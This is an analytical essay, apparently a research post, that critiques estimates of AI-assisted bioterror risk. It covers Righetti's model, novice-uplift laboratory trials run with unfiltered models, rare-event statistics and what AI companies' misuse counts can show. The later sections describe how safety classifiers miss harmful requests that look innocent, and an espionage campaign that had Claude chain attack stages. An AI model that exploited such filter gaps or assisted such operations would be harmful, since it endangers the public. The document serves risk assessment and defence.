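|---|---|---|
| People able to make the virus and get past the obstacles | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15%–12.75%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers: yearly chance | 0.1% (0.01%–1%) | 0.6% (0.1%–3.3%) |
| Reviewers: expected deaths a year | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

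The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less willing to attack. A 1.05% chance each year adds up to about 5% over five years, which many people would call a serious risk, as Amodei does.

In another scenario, AI also helps find viruses that are more likely to spread and would kill more people. The yearly chance rises only to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000, so the harm from each successful attack can matter more than the number of attacks.

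### Why the printed numbers do not multiply exactly

Multiplying the inputs gives a baseline chance of 0.15%, the same as the published figure. The expected deaths do not match, because 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750, but Righetti published 2,000. In the AI scenario, the inputs give about 28,000 expected deaths, twice the published number.

The difference arises from the simulation, which picked a value for each input from its range, multiplied the values, and repeated this 100,000 times. Righetti reported the median, with half of the results above it and half below. His range for deaths is very lopsided. If it follows the lognormal curve he generally used, half of the epidemics would kill fewer than about a million people, but a few very large ones would raise the average to around 2.5 million. The printed input for deaths is therefore close to an average, while the published result is a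 median.

Adding the groups together has a similar effect. Righetti puts the yearly chance of an attack at 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05% for the three groups, which add up to 0.5%, but he gives 1% for all three together. When ranges have a long upper tail, the median of the total is usually higher than the sum of the medians.

A median is also a poor measure of expected harm because it doesn't reflect how large the results above it are. If the simulated deaths follow a lognormal distribution, the published ranges imply averages about four times the medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year in the baseline and 58,000 with AI. These figures are rough, but an average is the better measure for comparing the risk with the benefits of AI, since the most deadly outcomes account for so much of the expected harm.

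### If intent is ten times lower

Righetti multiplies his inputs, so if the share of people who try falls to a tenth in every group, the results also fall to a tenth. The yearly chance of an epidemic drops to about 0.015% in the baseline and 0.1% with AI, and expected yearly deaths drop to 200 and 1,400. AI still makes an epidemic seven times as likely, but it adds 1,200 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000.

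A cut of this size is quite plausible. Righetti's range for PhDs runs from 0.03 to 3 per million, and one of his comparisons appears to contain an error. In his main text, he says that Americans have plotted to assassinate their president about 32 times per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 times per million people each year. In his appendix, he divides the same 32 plots by about 175 million adults over the years since the Second World War and gets one plot per 400 million person-years. The appendix is right, so the corrected rate is 0.0025 per million, less than a tenth of the rate he chose for graduates.

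More people may also intend attacks than the public record shows, because it misses many plots. It contains about eight American incidents this century involving one plant toxin, or roughly one every three years. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year in the United States intend to use the toxin. If they are right, the public record understates intent by a factor of about 30. Government agencies may have better evidence, but they have reasons not to publish it.

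Righetti and Amodei also disagree about who is most likely to try. Amodei expects a trained virologist to be less likely than a disturbed loner to want mass death. Righetti assumes PhDs are ten times as willing as graduates to attempt an attack, because they know it is possible and have a better chance of succeeding. At least four of his reviewers thought technical training made radicalisation less likely, and two argued the opposite.

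This disagreement matters a lot for the AI scenario. If the newly capable people were as willing as Righetti thinks PhDs are, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 7%. The anthrax letters are not enough evidence to resolve the disagreement, because one suspect is too few to establish a rate.

### What the reviewers agreed on

Six of the eleven reviewers were specialists in biology, biosecurity or related fields. The other five were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Righetti deliberately chose specialists with different published views. He asked the reviewers to spend about five hours on their estimates, which they could revise after seeing the group's results.

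Their medians are close to his, but this is weaker support than it seems, because they had read his estimates before making their own. They also disagreed with each other so strongly that some of their 90% ranges did not overlap. One reviewer did not think AI would solve a lone attacker's technical problems, while another thought AI might have a stronger effect in this area than others expected.

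In a larger survey, 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly risk without seeing Righetti's numbers. Their estimates rose from about 0.3% to about 2% in a comparable scenario. Both figures are about twice his, which he suggests is partly because the survey included epidemics caused by laboratory accidents and his model does not.

### Trials with novices

Of these inputs, researchers can most directly test the share of people able to make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), with Righetti as a senior author, report the largest public trial of hands-on laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Earlier trials were short or had at most ten participants.

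The team recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. They used harmless materials to work on five tasks that stood in for making a virus. The staff told them what to achieve but not how, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

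Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference far too small to be meaningful. However, Hong and colleagues found signs of a modest benefit. 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

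When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

The models helped least with exact technical choices, because they often gave wrong answers that a novice could not recognise. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do a task conveys tacit knowledge better than text does. However, more than half of the group without AI also learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

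This is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn ordinary novices into competent virologists. It does not completely rule out the ten-point increase in Righetti's scenario, because at the top of the range for the core tasks, AI would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 17%. The team calculated that a trial with so few successes had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

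With Righetti's inputs, a modest benefit for novices would change the risk little. If AI made everyone without a biology PhD 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and nobody became more willing to attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 0.17%. A 2.6-fold benefit would raise it to 0.21%. Doubling only the biology PhDs' success rate would raise it to 0.27%. The trial did not test PhDs, but AI may help them more than novices because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers.

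Specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of the trial's internet group and 27% of its AI group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both rates, and greatly overestimated the effect of AI. Righetti relied partly on forecasts from similar people for his model, so his AI scenario may have been further away in 2025 than those people believed.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks done on a computer from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. On a test of practical virology knowledge, their average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277.

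The two results are compatible because answering a question is only part of doing an experiment, so tests on computers probably overestimate how much AI helps a novice in the laboratory. But the trial may underestimate what a determined person could do. Forty per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, nobody could continue studying at home, and developers have since released much more capable models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

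The trial was easier than a real attempt in other ways. The organisers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let people do the tasks separately. This probably partly explains why 6.6% of the internet group finished, when Righetti had estimated that only 1% of graduates could make a virus.

### The objection about false precision

Critics of such models argue that multiplying guesses produces a number that looks more reliable than the guesses. One of Righetti's reviewers wrote that the process seemed to compound errors and that they lost track of their own views. Another found success in the laboratory and success outside it too intertwined to separate. Righetti also notes that two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions. Checking forecasts against outcomes cannot settle such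 a dispute, because the events almost never happen.

Righetti accepts that some of the uncertainty may be impossible to reduce, but replies that governments and AI companies have to make decisions anyway, and that a simple model with published inputs lets people see where they disagree. He gives ranges as well as single figures, and readers can change the inputs in an online version. He also wants such estimates to accompany discussion of the threat, since a number alone leaves out much of what specialists know.

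This is a good defence of using the model to compare assumptions. For example, it shows that helping novices matters much more if they also become more willing to attack, and that a trial of novices leaves out most of the baseline risk. Those conclusions would hold even if the inputs had large errors.

It is a weaker defence of using the results to decide whether AI has crossed a fixed limit. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths a year at about $100 billion, and argues that his scenario meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If intent were a tenth as common, there would be 1,200 extra deaths and about $10 billion in harm, which would barely meet the definition, if at all. Better laboratory trials could narrow the estimate of who is able to make a virus, but they cannot measure how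 many of those people would try.

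## What a record with no catastrophe can and cannot show

As far as anyone knows, no terrorist or lone attacker has ever caused an epidemic that killed more than 10,000 people, the threshold in Righetti's model. That record is at least as long as the period covered by the Global Terrorism Database, about fifty years. Doctors face a similar problem when none of their patients has yet suffered some rare complication, and have a standard way to work out how large the risk could still be.

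### The rule of three

Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, call it p, and that one year has no influence on the next. The chance of a single quiet year is 1 − p, and the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that still fits the record reasonably well, statisticians usually set the chance of the whole quiet period to 5%:

**(1 − p)^n = 0.05**

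Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. If the yearly chance were higher than 3/n, n years without a catastrophe would occur less than one time in twenty.

After fifty years without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the annual probability of one is 6% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 5.8% without the approximation. Righetti estimated 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, so a 6% chance means 150,000 expected deaths a year. The record does not rule out that figure, which is 40 times what his baseline inputs give.

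Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to keyhole surgery. Several teams had reported series of operations in which no patient died or lost a limb because of damage to a major blood vessel. The highest risk consistent with these results ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call an operation the method of choice based on one such study.

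### Upper bounds and best estimates

The figure of 150,000 deaths is a worst case, not a forecast. A record with no catastrophe is also compatible with a yearly chance of one in a million. Choosing a best estimate from the range of possible values requires information from outside the record.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much prior expectations can change a risk estimate. In their example, a dye that radiologists have used for years causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients (0.15%). A new dye has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on its risk, twelve times the old dye's rate. But before the trial, doctors would have expected the two dyes to be about equally safe. When Winkler and colleagues combined a reasonable version of that expectation with the results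 from the 167 patients, the upper bound fell to 0.11% and the best estimate to 0.022%.

Statisticians sometimes try to stay neutral by starting from an assumption that favours no particular value. Winkler and colleagues point out that the usual neutral assumptions give very different estimates when the event has not yet happened. After fifty years without one, treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the outset gives a best estimate of 1.9% a year. Another common assumption, which puts more weight near 0 and 100%, gives 1.0%, and a third, which puts nearly all the weight on those two extremes, gives zero. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the expected deaths are about 48,000, 25,000 or zero a year.

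Anyone who treats the record as sufficient evidence by itself is therefore making an unstated assumption. Righetti's 0.15% is far below the upper bound because he used other evidence, mainly about how few people have both the skill and the wish to attack. That is a legitimate way to reach a low number, but confidence in the number then has to come from that other evidence.

### Two estimates that the record barely separates

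Righetti puts the chance of an epidemic each year at 0.15% in his baseline and about 1% in his AI scenario. The table gives the chance of a period with no epidemic at these two rates and at two higher ones.

| Yearly chance | Expected deaths a year | 10 quiet years | 50 quiet years | 270 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 3,750 | 99% | 93% | 67% |
| 1% | 25,000 | 90% | 61% | 7% |
| 6% | 150,000 | 54% | 5% | practically zero |
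| 10% | 250,000 | 35% | 0.5% | practically zero |

Fifty years without a catastrophe are likely whether the annual risk is 0.15% or 1%, though about 1.5 times as likely at the lower figure. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely should now favour the lower one only slightly, by 61 to 39.

The record would need about 270 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower figure by ten to one. It would have to start around 1756, a century before scientists established that microbes cause disease, so most of those years would provide no evidence about modern laboratories.

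The record is much more useful for ruling out high estimates. A 1970 estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe each year was almost certainly wrong, because at that rate the probability of fifty years without one would have been about 1 in 200.

### Heavy tails and the size of 9/11

A count of years without a catastrophe leaves out the smaller attacks that did happen. If small and large attacks follow the same pattern, the many small ones could help estimate how often very large ones occur. Clauset and Woodard (2013) tried this for terrorism of all kinds in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asking how surprising the attacks of 11 September 2001 were given all the others.

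Clauset and Woodard used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. The 9/11 attacks killed 2,749 people in New York, and the next largest event in the data killed about 500. The researchers left 9/11 out, fitted a curve to the rest, and calculated the chance that the same process would produce at least one attack the size of 9/11 in forty years.

Their main curve was a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of an attack of size x is proportional to x raised to a negative power. They estimated the exponent at 2.4 ± 0.1 for attacks with at least ten deaths. With that exponent, attacks that kill at least 100 people are 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 10, attacks that kill at least 1,000 are 25 times rarer again, and the curve keeps falling at the same rate for larger attacks.

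Human height, by contrast, has a thin tail. Clauset explained the difference in a 2010 blog post, *Statistical Analysis of Terrorism*. If the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average, about 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record (2.72 metres). One would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

The chance that an attack with at least ten deaths reaches 2,749 deaths is (2,749 ÷ 10)^−1.4, or about 1 in 2,600. The database has 994 attacks with at least ten deaths, so the expected number of 9/11-sized attacks is 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 32%. Clauset and Woodard repeated this calculation on thousands of random resamplings of the data, and also tried two curves with somewhat thinner tails that fit about as well. Their estimates of that chance ranged from 11% to 35%, and they concluded that 9/11 was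 not a statistical outlier.

They then forecast the chance of another attack of that size between 2012 and 2021, under three assumptions about how common terrorism would be.

| Deadly attacks a year | Log-normal curve | Stretched exponential curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 ("optimistic") | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| 2,000 ("status quo") | 19% | 31% | 46% |
| 10,000 ("pessimistic") | 64% | 82% | 94% |

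No such attack occurred. *Hamas's October 7 Attack*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, still ranks 9/11 as the deadliest terrorist attack since 1970. The quiet decade is limited evidence against the high forecasts in the bottom row, because those assumed a level of terrorism that Clauset and Woodard considered pessimistic. In the status quo row, a decade without such an attack had a probability of 54% under the power law and 81% under the log-normal curve. The ratio is again 1.5, so ten quiet years distinguish these two curves about as weakly as fifty distinguish 0.15% from 1%.

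### Criticism of the estimate

In their comment on the article, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, Reich and Porter (2013) fitted a more flexible curve to the same data, again without 9/11. Their estimate of the chance of a 9/11-sized event in forty years was 8.9% when they used all attacks with more than 10 deaths, 1% with more than 50, and practically zero with more than 100. They argued that moderate attacks may be a poor guide to extreme ones, much as ordinary thunderstorms are a poor guide to rainfall from tropical storms.

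Mohler (2013) found a similar problem with explosives, which Clauset and Woodard had given the highest chance of any weapon, 37%, of causing a 9/11-sized attack. The power law fitted the 40 or 50 deadliest bombings badly, and a curve with a separate slope for those attacks lowered the estimated chance to about 4%. He also doubted that every kind of weapon could kill about 37,000 people, yet a power law with an exponent of 2.4 gives a 1% chance that the deadliest of 994 attacks would kill at least that many.

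The margins of error may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. The ranges should have contained that answer 90% of the time. They did in four of the six tests, but in the other two they contained it only 64% and 71% of the time.

Clauset and Woodard replied in their *Rejoinder* that researchers have proposed mechanisms that would produce a power law in terrorism, and that no other curve has this support. They added that raising the threshold leaves fewer attacks to fit, so a flexible curve may fit chance patterns in the data. Reich and Porter had only 33 attacks above 100 deaths. But Clauset and Woodard conceded that there is no clear statistical way to choose between curves that differ at the extremes.

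Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, is evidence for the heavier tails. The power law predicts about one attack at least that large in forty years like those in the database. Reich and Porter's best fit for attacks with more than 100 deaths puts the odds at tens of thousands to one against. This is a single case, and some people would class it as an act of war. Schoenberg (2013) had warned that what counts as terrorism, and where one attack ends and the next begins, is often a matter of opinion. Still, a curve that makes both 9/11 and 7 October nearly impossible probably underestimates the chance of large attacks.

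If Reich and Porter are right that the largest attacks have different causes from the rest, the argument from low rates is no stronger. A forecaster who relied on their curve in August 2001 would have put the chance of an attack like 9/11 near zero. He could have learned nothing from the ordinary attacks about the process that was about to produce one.

None of these estimates applies directly to biological attacks. Clauset and Woodard note that chemical and biological attacks can be very large but have been rare at every size, and the databases contain too few deadly ones to fit a reliable curve.

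### Why a small sample usually understates the average

Suppose 999 of 1,000 incidents cost $1 each and the other costs $1 million. The true average is about $1,000. An investigator who samples 50 incidents has a 95% chance of missing the expensive one and will then report an average of $1. In the remaining 5% of cases, the investigator will usually report about $20,000. The errors cancel out over many such investigations, but nearly every investigator underestimates the cost.

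Less extreme distributions have the same problem. Under the power law with an exponent of 2.4, attacks with at least ten deaths kill 35 people on average. In half of all samples of 50 such attacks, no attack would kill more than about 210 people, and the expected average in those samples is only 25 deaths. About 40% of deaths come from the 4% of attacks that kill 100 people or more.

Clauset and Woodard fitted a power law with an exponent of 1.93 to cross-border attacks. A power law with an exponent of 2 or less has no finite average, so the average of a sample tends to keep growing as the sample does. The size of the human population limits how many people a real attack can kill, but the average may still depend mostly on events larger than any yet recorded.

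Tin and colleagues counted 33 biological attacks, which killed nine people in total, or 0.27 per attack. If one attack in 10,000 caused an epidemic with 2.5 million deaths, the true average would be at least 250 deaths per attack, about 900 times the recorded average. There would still be a 99.7% chance that none of the 33 attacks caused one.

### Changing conditions

The rule of three assumes that the chance of an event stays the same every year. White (2013) gives an example of what happens when it changes. Nobody had assassinated an American president by 1864, so a forecaster relying on that record would have expected no assassinations over the next forty years. Assassins killed three of the ten presidents who held office between 1865 and 1901, and have killed one since. Even the rule of three would have given an upper bound of only 4% a year in 1864, which implies one or two assassinations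 by 1901. With so few cases, some of this could be luck, and White calls the example hardly definitive.

Terrorism has changed even faster. In Clauset and Woodard's data, the number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed at least ten people stayed near 8%. A forecaster could have been right about the severity of attacks and still been wrong about their number by a factor of 20. Mohler thought this uncertainty about frequency contributed more to the spread of the forecasts than the choice of curve did.

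When conditions change, the count of relevant quiet years starts again. In Righetti's AI scenario, a new tool raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%. The next ten years would still have a 90% chance of being quiet, so people would probably see no sign that the risk had become seven times as high. Three quiet years under the new conditions would exclude almost nothing, because the exact upper bound on the yearly chance would still be 63%.

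Successful protection can also produce a record with no catastrophe. Clauset and Woodard point out that their data contain only attacks that got past the prevention in place at the time, so their estimates assume that similar prevention continues. If guarded laboratories and checks on buyers have kept biological attacks rare, the low rate is a reason to keep those protections. People who cite it as a reason to remove them are using a rate recorded with protections in place to predict how often attacks would happen without them.

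Forecasts can also change conditions. Schoenberg notes that people may react to a prediction about terrorism in ways that make it come true or fail, a difficulty earthquake forecasters do not have.

### Missing attacks and missing observers

A record with no events may only mean that nobody was looking. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking, when a treatment is said to have caused no harm, how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they followed for how long. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about crime. If 99% of a city's residents report that they have not been burgled, burglary must be rare there, provided they are telling the truth. The same answer from only 10% of residents is much weaker evidence.

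The rule of three can be adjusted for attacks that go unrecognised. If investigators would recognise only half of all attacks, fifty years without a recognised attack provide about as much evidence as twenty-five years in which every attack would be recognised. The upper bound on the attack rate then doubles from 6% to 12% a year. If investigators would recognise only one attack in ten, the bound rises to nearly 60%.

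Schoenberg thought it unlikely that many large terrorist attacks were missing from the databases. People would notice an epidemic that killed millions, but they might never establish that someone had started it on purpose. Investigators at first blamed the Oregon poisonings, which were deliberate, on poor hygiene. Failed attempts and small attacks are much easier to miss, and these are the events that would give governments warning.

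Catastrophes that kill everyone leave nobody to record them. Imagine 2,000 inhabited planets. Half have a 0.15% chance of extinction each year, and the other half have a 1% chance. After fifty years, about 928 of the safer planets and 605 of the more dangerous ones still have inhabitants. All of these surviving planets have the same record of fifty years without an extinction, whichever risk they faced.

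Some philosophers conclude that such a record is no evidence about the risk of extinction, since no historian could have seen anything else. Others treat survival as weak evidence of safety. They reply that a historian who doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on should still bet on the safer kind, because 61% of the surviving planets are safe ones, the same figure that the ordinary calculation gives.

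This dispute matters only for catastrophes that would leave few or no survivors. An epidemic of the size Righetti modelled would leave billions of people alive to record it, so its absence from the record is ordinary evidence.

### Harms nobody has listed

All these methods start from a known kind of event. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on risks from the most advanced AI, divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. An estimate based only on past losses in effect gives the last two groups a probability of zero. The paper calls this mistake the Lucretius problem, the writer Nassim Taleb's name for the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst thing already seen.

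The American government's terrorism insurance programme deals with part of the problem by sending insurers a detailed description of an attack that has never happened and asking what it would cost them. Carpenter and colleagues want to do this routinely for AI. One team would write detailed scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate the probability and losses for each. They would repeat the exercise, and each round would identify some harms that nobody had previously imagined. The groups would be separate because people who have invented a vivid disaster are badly placed to judge how likely it is.

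Carpenter and colleagues expect the procedure to reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency. People can roughly estimate the probability of a five-step scenario, which is hard to do for a vague worry that AI will destroy civilisation. If each step has an even chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a probability of about 3%.

The underwriters would still have no data on events that have never occurred, so their figures would be educated guesses like Righetti's. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot remove this kind of uncertainty. They also want the organisers to publish each scenario along with the estimates, but a realistic biological attack scenario with enough detail for underwriters to price could help an attacker. The organisers would therefore have to keep some of the most useful scenarios secret.

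### What the sceptics get right

Almost any restriction, even a ban on the microscope, can look justified if the worst case is limited only by imagination. A one-in-a-billion yearly chance of killing all eight billion people alive comes to eight expected deaths a year, which most governments would tolerate for a useful technology. If the count also includes ten quadrillion people who might live in the future, the same probability gives ten million expected deaths a year.

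The same argument can be made against a ban, which might have a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a discovery that would have saved everyone. If the stakes are unlimited, the answer depends entirely on which tiny probabilities someone chooses to include. Sceptics are right to ask for some evidence that a catastrophe could happen, such as a mechanism that specialists find plausible, before anyone multiplies its probability by an enormous number of deaths.

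They can also object to using upper bounds in the name of caution. Smith, a colleague of Winkler, had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare genetic disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Winkler and colleagues used the rule of three to get an upper bound on how often the test raises a false alarm. Because this bound exaggerated the false-alarm rate, it put the chance that she was ill at less than 2%, compared with 5.3% using their best estimate of the rate.

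Comparing technologies by their upper bounds can also mislead. The bound is 26% a year after ten years without a catastrophe and 6% after fifty, so a new technology will always look more dangerous than an old one, even if both are equally safe. Eypasch similarly warns that a wide range from a small study of a surgical operation does not mean that the operation is riskier.

The sceptics' best evidence comes from people who have had a real opportunity to attack. Righetti's inputs imply that about 19,500 people with PhDs in laboratory biology could make a dangerous virus and get past the practical obstacles. Over twenty years, that is 390,000 person-years of opportunity. If none of them tried, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 8 per million on the share who try each year. That would rule out a rate of one in 10,000 a year, which predicts 39 attempts over the same period.

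This uses the record much better than counting years without a catastrophe does, because thousands of people made a choice in each of those years. But the bound is still about 25 times the 0.3 per million that Righetti chose, and it depends on his low-confidence guess about how many people are capable. It also covers only trained and supervised scientists, not strangers with a new tool.

### When a low rate is good evidence

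Payment cards are an example of a low rate that can be trusted. Suppose a bank introduces a new type of card and sees no fraud in the first million purchases. By the rule of three, at most about 3 purchases in a million are fraudulent. If the card has a limit of $5,000, the expected loss is at most about 1.5 cents per purchase. The bank can be fairly confident of this without knowing how thieves think.

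The calculation works partly because the limit caps the harm. A bound on the probability bounds expected harm only if we know how bad the worst case is. Attackers exploit a fairly steady share of software flaws, but the harm has no such cap, and one exploit like EternalBlue can do more damage than a thousand ordinary ones.

The million purchases are also close to being a million separate trials. Fifty years of biological terrorism contain far fewer separate trials than the length of the record suggests, because attacks have depended on whether one of a very few interested groups was active. Only two of those groups, Aum Shinrikyo and R.I.S.E., clearly wanted to kill on a huge scale. If we count each as one trial, two failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 78% per group.

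Banks hear about most fraud within weeks because customers read their statements and complain. Drug companies can't rely on complaints in the same way. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators advise companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from voluntary reports by doctors and patients. A count of misuse has the same weakness if it depends on victims or bystanders noticing it and choosing to report it.

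The bank's figure will remain valid only while thieves have the same tools and the same reasons to prefer other targets. If somebody starts selling a device that copies the card, the bank can no longer predict much about the next million purchases from the first million. The bank therefore has to watch for such devices as well as for fraud.

Finally, the bank can recover from a mistake. It can block a stolen card in minutes and change its rules in days, so relying on a misleading record might lead to a few weeks of losses. A laboratory that publishes a dangerous method because nobody has misused similar ones can't withdraw it after the first attack. Publishing would be safe only if the rate of misuse stayed low for as long as anyone could use the method.

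## What AI companies' counts of misuse measure

A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, and Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 report that AI companies now see threats in real-world use that even governments cannot. But people harmed with the help of a chatbot will rarely know which chatbot was used, so an AI company gets few complaints like those that alert banks to card fraud, and it depends mostly on its own searches.

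### From a filter to a published case

The count starts with automated filters. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that the company uses versions of Claude as "classifiers", each built to detect particular violations of its rules, and can run several at once during a conversation. The company also checks uploaded images against databases of known child abuse images and accepts reports from users. The filters miss harmful requests that look innocent, and anything nobody designed them to detect. The company can count the messages it checks, but dividing flags by messages would give the rate at which the filters flag messages, not the rate of misuse.

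A new filter can raise the count even if users behave as before. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic reported 613 items to the American clearing house for child abuse material, and the only detection method it described was matching against databases of known material. A year later it made 15,079 reports in six months. Of those, 2,018 came from a classifier that recognises images missing from the databases.

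Investigators then review only some of the flagged accounts, so they miss cases they don't have time for, and they can read only what the company has kept. The denominator at this stage is the number of flags. If a company published that number and the number of confirmed cases, outsiders could see how often its filters are right, but Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the web page with its enforcement figures, gives neither.

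It does give the number of banned accounts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but they do not measure dangerous use. Anthropic (2025) gave breaches of its Usage Policy as the only reason for bans, while Anthropic (2026) added breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries may use Claude. Anthropic (2026) does not break down the latest figures by reason or give the total number of accounts, so nobody outside the company can work out what share of accounts it banned or how many bans related to weapons or hacking.

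The number of banned accounts is also a poor measure of how many people misuse a model, because one organisation can run thousands of accounts and several people can use the same one. In its September report, Anthropic attributed more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to a single effort by operators linked to Alibaba, who were using Claude's answers to train a rival model. Another account served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

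The appeals data do not show how many bans were mistakes. If the 11% success rate applied to every ban in early 2026, about 1.2 million would have been mistakes. That estimate is probably too high, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The 42,000 successful appeals amount to 0.4% of the bans, but the true share of mistakes is probably higher, because many innocent people will not bother to appeal.

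Finally, the company chooses a few cases to publish. Anthropic picks the most notable and novel ones, which leaves out ordinary misuse, so dividing the number of published cases by any total would not give a rate of misuse. Other companies select cases too. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026) notes that in the same week Google described one person who had asked its Gemini model for a complete guide to making biological weapons. Google's one case and Anthropic's five are no evidence of whose users are more dangerous.

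A company could estimate the true rate of common kinds of misuse, such as spam or simple fraud, by having investigators review a random sample of accounts, whether or not a filter had flagged them. But if one user in a million is malicious, a random sample of 10,000 accounts has a 99% chance of containing no malicious users.

### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Filters and investigators had found many more, but Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail on record to match each user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

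Each user received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The score adds these parts instead of multiplying them, so a case still registers if one part is missing, such as when someone has built working malware but has no known victim. The score therefore measures how much attention a case deserves, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

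The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues took this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, but acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the increase.

Better detection could, in principle, explain the entire rise in the share of banned users who are higher-risk. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk attackers are active in each half of the year. If the company catches 20% of both groups in the first half, it bans 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk users, so 33% of those banned are higher-risk. If in the second half it catches 50% of the higher-risk attackers and still 20% of the low-risk ones, it bans 200 low-risk and 250 higher-risk users, and the higher-risk share rises to 56% although the attackers have not changed.

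There is some evidence that they did change. Requests for help with finding accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9% and those for help with automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while those for help with building malware and other tools fell by 12%. This suggests that attackers had begun to use AI during break-ins as well as in preparing for them. However, the evidence comes from the same selected accounts, and the score would also rise if better models contributed more to the same requests. The trend is probably partly real, but the study can't show how much of it is. Guru and colleagues also claim that the total number of attackers is growing, but a sample chosen for its detailed records can't show that.

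Surprisingly, technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. Leaving it out hardly changed the ranking of the 832 users, and the top six stayed in the same order. The number of techniques a user tried was an equally weak guide to risk. The median user got help with 16, a number that five years earlier might have indicated a well-resourced group.

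This is probably because the model now supplies much of the skill. Users differed more in what they asked it to do. The 54 who used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all users. The operators of a spying campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 scored 100. They used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk users, but they had built software that let Claude link the stages of an attack and make many of the decisions itself.

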